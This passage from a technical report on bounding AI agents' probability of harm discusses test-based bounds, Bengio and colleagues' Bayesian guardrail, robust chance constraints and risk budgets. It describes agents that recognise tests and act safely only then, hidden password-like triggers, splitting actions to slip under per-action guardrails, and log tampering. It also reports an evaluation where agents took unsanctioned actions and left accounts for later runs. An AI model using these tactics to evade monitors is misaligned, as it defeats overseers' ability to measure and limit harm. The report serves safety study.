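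Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of a specific harmful text or keyword, which takes little computation but only approximates the probability of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts from importance-sampling estimates of the harm probability itself. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the remaining 70%, and the predictions were accurate.

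A forecast from a straight line fitted to ten points is not guaranteed to be correct. It can't account for a kind of prompt that is missing from the test set and follows a different pattern from the rest. Jones and colleagues also assume that the prompts in testing and in use come from the same distribution.

### Where the assumptions fail for AI agents

The 3/δ rule holds only if the test runs are independent and drawn from the conditions of use, and if the agent behaves in tests as it does in use. For AI agents, any of these assumptions can fail.

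**The bound applies only to the conditions tested.** Suppose a file agent passes 3,000 tests without losing data, but 5% of customers' tasks are of a kind the tests didn't include, and the agent loses data in a tenth of those. Its failure rate in use is then at least 0.5%, five times the bound that the tests seemed to establish. Even small differences can matter. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat the safety training, the estimated probability of harm sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude, in one case rising from 5 in a trillion to 0.15%. If the developer tests in a simulator, the bound applies only to the simulated world, and if they retrain the agent afterwards, the results apply to a policy no longer in use.

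**Dependent runs.** A developer might reach 3,000 runs by repeating 100 tasks 30 times each. If the agent either always or never fails at a given task, this amounts to only 100 independent tests, and a perfect score supports a bound of 3% instead of 0.1%. When no run fails, the developer can't estimate how strong the dependence is from the results, because there are no failures to check for clustering by task.

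Runs can also affect one another directly. In the evaluation AISI reported, one agent left behind accounts and other material that later agents found and used. AISI also attributes most of the unsanctioned actions to a single sustained line of activity. The ten affected runs are therefore not ten independent failures, and the true uncertainty is greater than the 4% to 15% interval.

**Recognised tests.** An agent may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Suppose it recognises a fraction w of test runs and always behaves safely in those, but otherwise fails with the same probability p as in use. Its failure rate in tests is then (1 − w) × p, and the number of failure-free runs needed rises to

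n ≈ 3 / ((1 − w) × δ)

For δ = 0.1%, a developer needs 30,000 runs if the agent recognises 90% of tests and 300,000 if it recognises 99%. If it recognises every test, no number of runs is enough. The developer doesn't usually know what fraction of tests the agent recognises, and the formula underestimates the number of runs needed if the agent is best at recognising the tests in which it would otherwise cause harm.

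Recognition can also bias the estimate in the other direction, because an agent that believes it is in a fictional exercise may take actions it would avoid if it thought real people were involved. AISI could not determine when its agents understood that their actions were real, and described the evidence as mixed. So we don't know whether the 8.2% figure is too high or too low.

Wu and Hilton suggest a way to look for an agent that behaves well only in tests. The developer would define a distribution of inputs that gives every situation the agent might meet in use at least some small probability, then estimate how often the agent would do something catastrophic on that distribution. Realistic inputs might make up only a tiny fraction of it, so the developer would have to detect extremely rare events. If the agent waits for a signal that testers can't reproduce, such as a password, searching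 for failures won't help, and the developer would have to use the model's internals to make the estimate. So far, researchers have tested methods that do this only on single tokens in models with at most four layers.

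## What if the model of the world is wrong?

Tests show how an agent behaves in the situations they include. To bound the chance of harm in other situations, a designer has to use a model of the world, and several models may fit the available data.

### Whose probability is it?

Suppose a file agent is about to run an unfamiliar command. Model A gives a one-in-a-million chance that the command destroys a customer's only copy of a file, and Model B gives one in a thousand. The designer considers A more plausible and assigns it a weight of 0.9, leaving 0.1 for B. The allowed failure probability δ is one in a hundred thousand. "The probability of harm" could then mean any of three numbers:

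| Reading | Probability of harm | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| The favoured model, A | 1 in a million | Yes |
| The average, 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.1 × 10⁻³ | About 1 in 10,000 | No |
| The cautious figure, from B | 1 in 1,000 | No |

The average is the expected number of lost files if the weights are right. Nearly all of it comes from Model B, so halving B's weight would roughly halve the average, while a tenfold error in A's figure would barely change it. But over a million such commands, the agent will destroy about one file if A is true and about 1,000 if B is true, both far from the average of 100.

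The example combines the two kinds of uncertainty described earlier: chance within a run, which *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) calls "internal uncertainty", and doubt about the model, which it calls "parameter uncertainty". More data can show which model is true but can't remove the chance within a run.

The weights often rest on judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the objection that AI risk, unlike the risk to the space shuttle *Challenger*, has no objective probabilities behind it. It replies that the difference is one of degree, since the shuttle's engineers had no large statistical trials either, and risk managers regularly have to use imprecise and contested expert estimates. This is a good reason to use such weights when a decision can't wait, but it doesn't make a bound calculated from them more accurate.

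### Limiting only the doubt about the model

Delage and Mannor's percentile optimisation of 2010 applies a probability limit to parameter uncertainty alone. As Nguyen, Lisser and Singh (2022), in *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes*, present it, the problem is to

maximise y subject to P(E[R | model] ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ζ

Here E[R | model] is the policy's average return if a given model is true, and P is the probability over models. We write ζ for the allowed chance of being wrong about the model, to keep it separate from δ. Because E[R | model] averages over the randomness within each run, the constraint would not limit how often individual runs went badly if the designer knew the model exactly.

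A designer could adapt the idea to harm by requiring P(p ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − ζ, where p is the failure probability under each model. In the example, p is below one in a hundred thousand with 90% confidence, so the command passes at that level but fails at 95%. It would still pass at 90% if Model B made the loss of the file certain, because the criterion doesn't account for how bad the excluded models are. Value-at-risk similarly doesn't account for how large rare losses are.

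How hard the problem is to solve depends on what is uncertain. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Delage and Mannor showed that the problem is convex and standard software can solve it if the rewards are normally distributed and the transition probabilities are known. The problem becomes intractable when the transition probabilities are uncertain, and *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) describes optimising the criterion as NP-hard.

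A common substitute is to find a region that contains the true parameters with probability at least 1 − ζ, then choose the policy with the best worst-case performance in that region. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) does this for problems of moderate size, and with confidence at least 1 − ζ, the resulting policy performs at least as well as its worst case in the region. Lu and Yi's certificate applies the same principle by using the most harmful transition probabilities compatible with the samples.

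### A guardrail that weighs competing theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose bounding the probability that each action causes harm just before the agent takes it. Their guardrail uses a list of theories, each of which is a complete model of how the observations arise. Every theory starts with a prior weight. After each observation, the system multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory gave to that observation, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1, which gives the posterior weights.

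Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote could overrule that member. Following whichever member predicts the most harm would be safe, but an implausible theory could then block every action. The guardrail therefore takes both plausibility and predicted harm into account. For a proposed action, the cautious theory is the one with the largest value of

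posterior weight × probability of harm

The guardrail rejects the action if the cautious theory's probability of harm exceeds δ. In the file example, the product is 0.0000009 for Model A and 0.0001 for Model B, so B is the cautious theory. The guardrail blocks the command because B's probability of harm, one in a thousand, exceeds δ.

**Independent data.** If the observations are independent draws from the true theory, and that theory is on the list, its posterior weight approaches 1. Eventually it is larger than any other theory's weight. Writing w for weight and h for probability of harm, we then have

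w(true) × h(cautious) ≥ w(cautious) × h(cautious) ≥ w(true) × h(true)

The left-hand inequality holds because the true theory has the largest weight, and the right-hand one holds because the cautious theory has the largest product. Dividing by w(true) shows that the cautious theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true theory's.

Suppose the developer runs the command in supervised trials and no file is lost. After 3,000 trials, B's weight has fallen from 10% to about 0.6% and the average probability of harm is about 6.5 in a million, which is within the limit. The guardrail still blocks the command because B remains the cautious theory. After about 4,700 harmless trials, A replaces B as the cautious theory and the guardrail allows the command.

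The 3/δ rule would require 300,000 trials for the same limit. The guardrail needs far fewer because the list contains only two theories, and 4,700 harmless trials are strong evidence against a risk of one in a thousand. They would be weak evidence against a third theory with a risk of one in 20,000, which is five times the limit. Using fewer trials is therefore justified only if there are good reasons to leave such theories off the list.

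The theorem also guarantees the bound only after a finite but unspecified number of observations. Before then, an unlucky sample may give the true theory a low weight. Bengio and colleagues note that convergence rates are available under further assumptions.

An agent's observations usually depend on its earlier actions, so they aren't independent. The true theory's posterior weight may then never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall far below its prior weight, w₀. With probability at least 1 − ζ, it never falls below ζ × w₀.

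The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's weight, which doesn't increase on average. By Ville's inequality, such a non-negative quantity has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. If the true theory's weight starts at w₀ = 0.1, it therefore has at least a 95% chance of always staying above 0.005.

The guardrail can use this by taking the highest probability of harm among all theories that still have enough weight. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than ζ × w₀, then with probability at least 1 − ζ, the true theory always stays in the set and the bound always holds for every action. In the file example, an α of 0.004 keeps both models and gives a bound of one in a thousand, while an α of 0.2 drops B and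 gives a bound of one in a million.

The designer has to choose α without knowing which theory is true, and so without knowing its prior weight w₀. A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one but leaves less prior weight for each. With a million equally weighted theories and 95% confidence, α must be below one in 20 million, so the guardrail may have to include very unlikely theories.

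### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated agent that repeatedly chooses among ten actions. Each action has ten known features, each 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten 0s and 1s determines which features bring reward, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible theories, all with equal prior weight. The reward is the number of matching 1s plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the reward exceeds a threshold, an explosion ends the episode. An agent that seeks reward therefore favors the actions most likely to cause an explosion. Bengio and colleagues intended this to imitate conflicts between profit and safety.

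An episode lasted at most 25 steps, and ended early if the guardrail rejected every action. The experiment ran 10,000 episodes for each setting and compared four ways to estimate the probability of an explosion:

- **The true theory**, which a real guardrail wouldn't know, almost eliminated deaths when the rejection threshold was low enough. At a threshold of 10% per action deaths were common, as one would expect, since 25 actions with a 10% risk each would kill the agent in 93% of episodes.
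- **The average over theories** eliminated deaths at low thresholds. At higher thresholds the agent died often and generally earned less than with the true theory.
- **The cautious theory for independent data** rejected many safe actions. Its assumptions didn't hold here, because the agent's choices depended on earlier results.
- **The set of theories for dependent data** varied greatly with α. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few deaths and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and deaths were frequent. In between, it performed much like the average.

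For 95% confidence, the theorem requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Larger values gave valid bounds much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for the safer actions. When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

These conditions were favourable because the true theory was always on the list, the program could calculate every posterior weight exactly, and an explosion is easy to define. Even so, the guardrail's most cautious settings made the agent almost useless, and its middle settings had no clear advantage over a simple average.

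### What the guarantee assumes

The main assumption is that the true theory is among those considered and has a positive prior weight. Bengio and colleagues give a counterexample in which a coin is fair, but the only two theories are that it is biased towards heads and that it is equally biased towards tails. The posterior never settles, because each theory's weight keeps returning arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. If heads counts as harm, the guardrail will underestimate the risk whenever the tails theory has nearly all the weight.

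If the true theory is not on the list, Bengio and colleagues suggest using the listed theories closest to it in relative entropy, which measures how well a theory predicts the data overall. With independent data, the posterior concentrates on these theories. But a theory can predict the data well overall and still be badly wrong about rare harm.

Suppose a routine event occurs in half of all runs and harm occurs independently in one run in 1,000. Theory X gives the correct probability for the routine event but puts the probability of harm at one in a million. Theory Y gives the correct probability of harm but puts the probability of the routine event at 60%. After 10,000 runs, about ten of them harmful, X will almost certainly have nearly all the posterior weight. Y's small error about the routine event slightly lowers its weight on average in each run, and the total reduction is larger than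 the one X receives from the ten or so harmful runs. The guardrail will then use a probability of harm that is 1,000 times too low.

Bengio and colleagues hope that future bounds will need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong, rather than a single theory that is right about everything.

**Defining harm.** Each theory must assign a probability to harm, treated as a yes-or-no event. Bengio and colleagues propose that a person describe harm in ordinary language and that the system treat the possible interpretations as part of its uncertainty. For the file agent, if one theory counted an overwritten draft as data loss and another did not, the guardrail could use the stricter reading while both remained plausible. The system still needs data that carry information about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave producing those data to future work.

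Recorded harm also differs from actual harm. A theory about which harms occur and a theory about which harms appear in the log make the same predictions while the log is accurate, so data from that period cannot separate them. If the log fails, the evidence supports the theory about the log, because the system learns only from the log. Bengio and colleagues propose making α small, so that both theories probably remain in the set until the log first fails. If tampering with the log counts as harm under the theory about actual harm, the guardrail can try to block the first attempt.

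No computer could list and weigh every theory of a customer's systems. One of the paper's co-authors anticipated this objection when sharing Bengio's blog post about the work, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024), and agreed that obtaining the posterior is the hard part. The co-author describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

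Bengio proposes training a neural network to approximate the posterior and to search for cautious theories. He argues that the network's estimates can converge to the true posterior as computing power increases, without unlimited data, so more powerful systems could have tighter safety bounds. More computing power would reduce errors in the calculation, but it wouldn't add a missing theory to the list. Bengio leaves open how to stop an agent from learning to find loopholes in the network's risk estimates.

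A cautious guardrail may also block too much, since some simple theories could classify harmless actions as harmful no matter how much data the system collects. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, but don't bound how much useful work the guardrail would prevent.

### Planning for the worst distribution

A designer who doesn't trust any weights can require the bound to hold for every distribution in a chosen set:

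P(C > d) ≤ δ for every distribution in the set

This is a distributionally robust chance constraint. Nguyen and colleagues study a version in which the transition probabilities are known and the rewards are uncertain. As in Delage and Mannor's work, the constraint applies to a policy's average return given the rewards, so it limits the risk from uncertainty about the model but not the risk from randomness within a run.

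If the designer knows only the mean and covariance of the rewards, the policy needs the same margin as under Cantelli's inequality. For δ = 10% this is 3 standard deviations, compared with 1.3 for a normal distribution. If the true covariance could be up to four times the estimate, the margin doubles to 6 estimated standard deviations.

Nguyen and colleagues applied several such sets to a machine that deteriorates through ten states, with δ = 10%. If rewards are assumed to be normally distributed, the best policy never repairs the machine in the ninth state. If only the mean and covariance are known, the best policy repairs it in that state 64% of the time. Each repair there reduces the average profit for the period from 19.2 to 9.2. The computation was manageable, and the simpler versions remained practical with 10,000 states.

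Another option is to include every distribution within a certain distance of a best estimate. Xia, Liu and Lisser (2023), in *Distributionally robust chance constrained Markov decision process with Kullback-Leibler divergence*, measure the distance by relative entropy. The worst case then has a simple form, because the robust constraint is equivalent to an ordinary chance constraint under the best estimate, with a stricter limit δ′ in place of δ. For a maximum distance r, δ′ is the value below δ that satisfies

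δ ln(δ/δ′) + (1 − δ) ln((1 − δ)/(1 − δ′)) = r

Nguyen and colleagues used r = 0.01 in their machine example, a modest error that is about the distance between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57% of the time. The table shows what an error of this size requires.

| Limit that must hold in the worst case, δ | Limit under the best estimate, δ′ |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3% |
| 1% | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 60 million |
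| 0.01% | About 10⁻⁴⁸ |

For common failures, the extra caution is manageable. For rare failures, the set includes distributions in which failure is far more likely than under the best estimate, because moving a tiny amount of probability hardly changes the distance from that estimate. To reduce the penalty at δ = 0.1% to a factor of ten, the designer would need to know the distribution to within a distance of about 0.0014.

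### How small a calculated risk can be

Nobody could credibly claim to have calculated a failure probability of 10⁻⁴⁸, because the chance of a mistake in the calculation would be so much larger. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this problem with a formula:

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

A safety report gives only P(harm | sound), the probability of harm if the argument behind the estimate is sound. Suppose this probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the probability of harm if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The total probability of harm is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

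A credible bound on the probability of harm therefore can't be lower than P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed). Without evidence about how likely harm is if the argument is flawed, the designer can't assume that P(harm | flawed) is below 1, so the bound can't be lower than P(flawed).

Flaws in published research are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, though many were minor.

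Their main case is the safety of particle accelerators. One analysis put the risk that an accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory would create a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw. After the accelerator had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found one. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although people could only observe a planet that had survived. Their corrected bound was lower, at one in a trillion per year, so the original analysis had not understated the risk.

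*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the larger accelerator at CERN would cause a disaster. The paper argues that the chance of such a number being wrong is far greater than the number itself.

Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. A posterior over theories can represent doubt about which listed theory is true, but not a bug in the program that computes the weights, or an effect that every theory leaves out. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the relevant physics but left one reaction out of their model. The explosion was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

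A stated confidence level also limits how low a risk a guardrail can guarantee. Suppose a guardrail certifies a risk of one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that its world model is wrong. If the risk is 1% in that case, the overall risk is about 0.05%, or 500 times the certified figure.

Ord and colleagues argue that when a risk is estimated at one in a billion, a flaw in the estimate is a reason to worry, because almost any other value would be higher. They say this doesn't forbid every action that can't be proven safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems equally likely to do so. The argument also doesn't make every small probability suspect. Lotteries depend on probabilities below one in a million, but their operators control the mechanism and can check it against many draws.

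The floor falls if independent arguments support the same conclusion, because each can limit the harm if the others fail. In a 2008 analysis of the CERN accelerator, Giddings and Mangano argued that any black holes created there would decay. If they didn't decay, cosmic rays would make such black holes too. Those could be harmless while the accelerator's were dangerous only if black holes shed their electric charge rapidly, which current physics suggests they can't do. If both claims were wrong, the survival of dense stars would still rule out a rapid disaster.

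Testing can limit an AI agent's risk even if the model of the world is wrong, because counting failures doesn't require such a model. Suppose a calculation puts the risk at no more than one in a million but has a 1% chance of being flawed. With no other evidence, the credible bound is about 1%. If 3,000 harmless test runs justify a limit of 0.1% even when the calculation is flawed, the bound falls to 0.01 × 0.001 + 0.000001, or about 11 in a million, setting aside the test's own chance of error. This bound no longer holds if the tests and the calculation use the same mistaken definition of harm or leave out the same kind of task, because both can then be wrong at once.

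## Does a bound on each action or episode limit total harm?

Suppose each action of the file agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of destroying a customer's data. The agent takes about 1,000 actions per task, and customers start a million tasks a day. The total harm depends on how many actions the agent takes, and the chance of a day with unusually many failures depends on how correlated the failures are.

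### How small limits add up

Call one complete task an episode. Let ε be the limit on the probability that any one action causes harm, and let n be the number of actions in an episode. Then

P(at least one action causes harm) ≤ P(action 1 does) + … + P(action n does) ≤ n × ε

This is the union bound. The sum in the middle is the expected number of harmful actions, which is never less than the probability of at least one harmful action. The same was true of the expected number of unsafe steps earlier.

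If ε is one in a million and an episode has 1,000 actions, the probability of harm in an episode is at most one in a thousand. Over a day of one million episodes, the same sum comes to 1,000. Because a probability can't exceed 1, this sum doesn't usefully limit the probability of harm, but it does limit the expected number of harms. A one-in-a-million limit on each action therefore allows an average of up to 1,000 data losses a day.

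The bound holds whether or not failures are independent. Independence affects only the probability of at least one harm, which the table shows for an episode of 1,000 actions.

| How the failures are related | Risk per action: 1 in a million | Risk per action: 1 in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Never more than one per episode | 0.1% | 100% |
| Independent | 0.09995% | 63% |
| All actions fail together or none do | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

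When the failure probabilities add up to a small total, the union bound gives almost the same result as assuming independence. The probability of at least one failure is much lower than that total only if failures tend to occur in the same episodes, and this clustering does not reduce the expected number of files lost if each failure destroys a different file.

The bound holds only if the limit on each action accounts for what the agent has already done. Two changes to a backup system may each be harmless alone but destroy the backups together, so the designer has to assess the second change in light of the first. A guardrail that assesses each action just before the agent takes it, like the one Bengio and colleagues propose, can take earlier actions into account.

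A limit on each action also doesn't limit the number of actions. If episodes vary in length, n in the bound becomes the average length, and an agent that takes twice as many actions may cause twice as much harm. The agent can also get around the limit by splitting its work into smaller actions. A guardrail would block one command that deletes 1,000 files with a 0.1% risk of harm, but it would allow 1,000 commands that each delete one file with a one-in-a-million risk.

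### Copies with the same fault

Copies of a model have the same parameters and often run on the same software. If one copy misreads an unusual command, the others will probably misread it too. As with the thousand copies at the start of the report, this doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it makes the actual number much less predictable. If n episodes each fail with probability p, the variance of the number of failures is

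n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two episodes. For a million episodes a day and p = 0.1%, the mean is 1,000. If failures are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is about 32, so nearly every day brings between 900 and 1,100 losses. If ρ is 0.001, the standard deviation is about 1,000. This is a weak correlation: when one episode fails, the chance that another given episode fails rises only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

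In an extreme case, on one day in 1,000, a software supplier changes how a command works and every episode that day destroys data. The average is still 1,000 losses a day, but 999 days have none and one day has a million. A company that can restore 2,000 customers' files a day could cope with independent failures but not with a million losses in one day.

The operator may notice a shared fault quickly and fix it for every customer at once, which isn't possible with 1,000 unrelated failures. If the operator stops the agent within an hour on the bad day, and customers' tasks are spread evenly, about 42,000 customers lose data instead of a million, and the long-run average falls to about 42 a day. But stopping the agent helps only if the harm is visible straight away, and a customer may not discover a missing file for months.

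### Two permitted acts, one forbidden pair

The same arithmetic arises in moral philosophy. An absolutist holds that some kinds of act, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong however much good they would do. People are often unsure whether an act is of the forbidden kind, so the absolutist has to say how much risk makes it wrong. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three answers. If any risk above zero is enough, almost every act is wrong, and if only certainty is enough, the prohibition almost never applies. The third answer is a threshold between 0 and 1, which plays the role of δ.

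*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) raised the best-known difficulty for thresholds. In Tarsney's version of the example, from *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A bystander with a rifle can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. The bystander ought to shoot a skier who means to kill, but must never shoot one who is oblivious. Suppose the threshold for the chance of shooting an oblivious skier is 5%, and each skier independently has a 4% chance of being oblivious. Each shot is permitted on its own, but shooting both is not, because the chance that at least one skier is oblivious is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%.

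This violates a principle that Huemer finds hard to give up. If it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, then it should be right to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude acts that interact, like the two changes to the backup system. Huemer's example is a bomb with two wires, where cutting either one alone defuses it but cutting both sets it off.

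A designer can partly avoid the problem by setting one limit for each action and another for each episode. An absolutist can't do this as easily, because their threshold is supposed to mark the point at which an act becomes wrong. But the designer still has to decide which actions to count together, and the philosophers' replies are in effect different ways of deciding this.

**Counting the whole sequence.** If the threshold applies to the whole sequence, the first shot uses up most of the permitted risk and rules out the second. Huemer tests this idea on criminal trials. Suppose the threshold for punishing an innocent person is 1%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below one in 100,000. If each conviction carries nearly that much risk, the total reaches about 1% after 1,000 convictions. After a million, the courts have probably punished about ten innocent people. The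 rule would therefore prohibit almost any criminal justice system in a large society.

The rule must also specify whose acts count. If every court's acts count, each conviction anywhere raises the standard of proof for the next one. If only a person's own acts count, a juror who has served before may need more certainty to convict than a first-time juror. Tarsney also finds it implausible that one person may take a risk forbidden to another just because the other has used up more of a lifetime "moral risk budget".

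These consequences are less strange in engineering. In radiation protection, a worker who has received the maximum dose for the year can't do a job that a colleague with a lower dose still may, even if the extra dose would be equally dangerous to both. It is still difficult to decide whose actions count toward a budget. If every copy of an agent has its own budget, the company can take more risk by running more copies, but if all the copies share one budget, each copy's share shrinks as the product becomes more popular.

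In 2008, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied to Smith and Jackson that the threshold view avoids the paradox if the prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. The threshold then applies to the risk each person faces. Shooting the second skier adds nothing to the first skier's risk, so both shots are permitted.

Huemer objects with the case of a soldier in a just war who can end the war by any of three tactics, each of which would save many more lives than it takes. The soldier may kill enemy combatants, but the risk of killing any particular innocent person must not exceed 10%. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent. He can bomb a building with 500 people inside, with a 10% chance that all of them are innocent and a 90% chance that none are. Or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing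 a million innocent people.

| Tactic | Risk to each person | Expected innocent deaths | Within the 10% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the brother | 10.1% | 0.1 | No |
| Bomb the building | 10% | 50 | Yes |
| Destroy a random city | 10% | 1,000,000 | Yes |

A limit per customer has the same weakness. It prevents an agent from concentrating risk on a few people, which a limit on the average failure rate doesn't. But a daily limit of 0.1% per customer still allows an average of 1,000 in a million customers to lose data each day. Huemer also points out that the original paradox returns when two acts endanger the same person. Software that people use daily normally exposes the same person to risk repeatedly, and a risk of 0.1% a day becomes about 31% over a year.

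**Counting by choice.** Tarsney's own reply is to judge each choice separately and accept any combination of acceptable choices. If one bullet could kill both skiers, but the bystander could also shoot either skier alone, firing it would still count as two choices. But if the only options were to shoot both with one bullet or to shoot neither, there would be a single choice with a 7.8% risk, which would be unacceptable. Tarsney admits this is very counterintuitive, but argues that every absolutist has to accept something like it.

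His argument begins with a person who takes a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. It moves in small steps to a single button that takes 1,000 such risks at once, each involving different people. The chance of at least one innocent death is now about 99.996%, and the expected number is ten. We can then link the risks so that exactly ten innocent people always die. The expected number is still ten, but an absolutist must now forbid the act.

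A rule that judges each of an agent's choices separately amounts to a limit on single actions and has the same loophole. If a tool lets the agent delete files one at a time, emptying a folder takes 1,000 choices that each pass, but if the tool can delete only the whole folder, the agent makes one choice, which fails. The customer's overall risk may be the same in both cases.

Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, finds this loophole in any rule that ignores risks below a threshold. Suppose an hour in a quarantine ward carries an 80% chance of infection, or about 0.02% per second on average. A person who ignores risks that small can ignore each second in turn, and so the whole hour. Smith suggests deciding whether to ignore a risk by how much explanation the outcome would need, instead of by its probability. Infection in the first second would need no special explanation,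 so the visitor can't ignore that risk. But drawing the one poisoned pill from a pile of a billion wouldn't need any either, so under this test a designer could never ignore an agent's purely random failures, however rare.

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, rejects using arithmetic to set limits on risk. He argues that moral rules apply to intentional acts, and that a higher risk changes what kind of act someone is performing. Such rules typically involve no numerical probabilities, so a designer can't use them to determine how much total risk 1,000 actions may carry.

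Huemer concludes that the simplest solution is to drop absolute prohibitions and give every moral reason a finite weight W. A probability p of wrongdoing then counts p × W against an act. These weights add up, so two independent acts that are each worth the risk are also worth it together. Like the fixed penalty λ discussed earlier, this approach sets no maximum on total risk. Philosophers still disagree about whether absolutists need to make this concession. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* argues that absolutists can answer their critics with orthodox expected utility theory, while *Anton's Game* (Lazar 2016) explores the shortcomings of a simple expected-value approach to repeated decisions.

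Counting the whole sequence is the most useful of these replies for setting an agent's limit, because it is the only one that directly limits the probability of any harm in an episode.

### Sharing out a risk budget

Risk allocation divides the limit for the whole episode, δ, among the steps. If the probability of failure at each step t is at most its share δₜ, and the shares add up to no more than δ, the union bound guarantees the overall limit. Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2015) used the same bound in planning for space robots. They replaced the probability of any failure with the sum of the risks at each step, then penalized risk with the same weight at every step.

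As an example of allocation, suppose the file agent has a budget of 0.1% per task, or 1,000 in a million. A task has three stages, and the agent can do each stage carefully or quickly.

| Stage | Careful: risk per million, time | Quick: risk per million, time |
|---|---|---|
| Rename files | 10, 12 minutes | 50, 10 minutes |
| Merge duplicates | 100, 30 minutes | 600, 10 minutes |
| Move the database | 200, 40 minutes | 900, 35 minutes |

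An equal split allows each stage a risk of 333 in a million. The agent can then do only the renaming quickly, so the task takes 80 minutes, and the total risk is 350 in a million out of the 1,000 allowed. If the designer instead allows 50 in a million for renaming, 600 for merging and 200 for the database, the agent can do the renaming and merging quickly. The task then takes 60 minutes, with a total risk of 850 in a million.

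Taking extra risk only when it saves at least 2 minutes per 100 units, in every task, leads to the same choice. Merging quickly saves 20 minutes for 500 extra units of risk, or 4 minutes per 100, and renaming quickly saves 5 minutes per 100, so both are worth the risk. Moving the database quickly isn't, because it saves only 0.7 minutes per 100.

Even a good split wastes some of the budget if the designer fixes it in advance. When a task has no duplicates to merge, the agent could rename the files and move the database quickly for a total of 950 units, but a fixed share of 200 for the database rules this out. An adaptive plan can give later steps any share that the agent didn't use. But a risk the agent has taken uses up its share, even if no harm results. An agent that got back its 0.1% after every success could take 1,000 such risks in a row, and would cause harm 63% of the time.

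Under the kind of limit that Ayton and Williams use, the best adaptive plan is hard to compute because an action in one branch may earn enough reward to justify more risk in another. Their algorithm, Vulcan, avoids this by checking a condition on each possible history independently of the rest of the plan. If every history meets the condition, the whole plan meets the limit. Some good plans fail the condition, so Vulcan may miss the best one. In tests on problems small enough to solve exactly, its plans earned a few per cent less reward on average, and it ran 50 to 600 times faster than methods that explore every state. It also took three minutes to find a plan for a problem with about 35 trillion states.

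### Where the number comes from

We can use mathematics to divide δ, but not to decide what δ should be. Other industries have had to choose such numbers, each with its own unit of exposure. US and European guidance for large aircraft applies the one-in-a-billion target mentioned earlier to each catastrophic failure condition, per flight hour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks for damage to a reactor's core and for a large early release of radioactive material. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published limits for individuals and for major accidents in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

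| Tolerance | Number | Unit of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation: one catastrophic failure condition | 1 in a billion | Flight hour |
| US nuclear: core damage | 1 in 10,000 | Reactor-year |
| US nuclear: large early release | 1 in 100,000 | Reactor-year |
| HSE: upper limit for death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Person-year |
| HSE: broadly acceptable risk of death | 1 in a million | Person-year |
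| HSE: an accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | Year, for one major site |

The aviation figure comes from a risk budget with fixed shares. Regulators observed about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of these accidents to failures of the aircraft's systems. They therefore set a target of one in ten million per hour for all such failures combined. They then made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the target.

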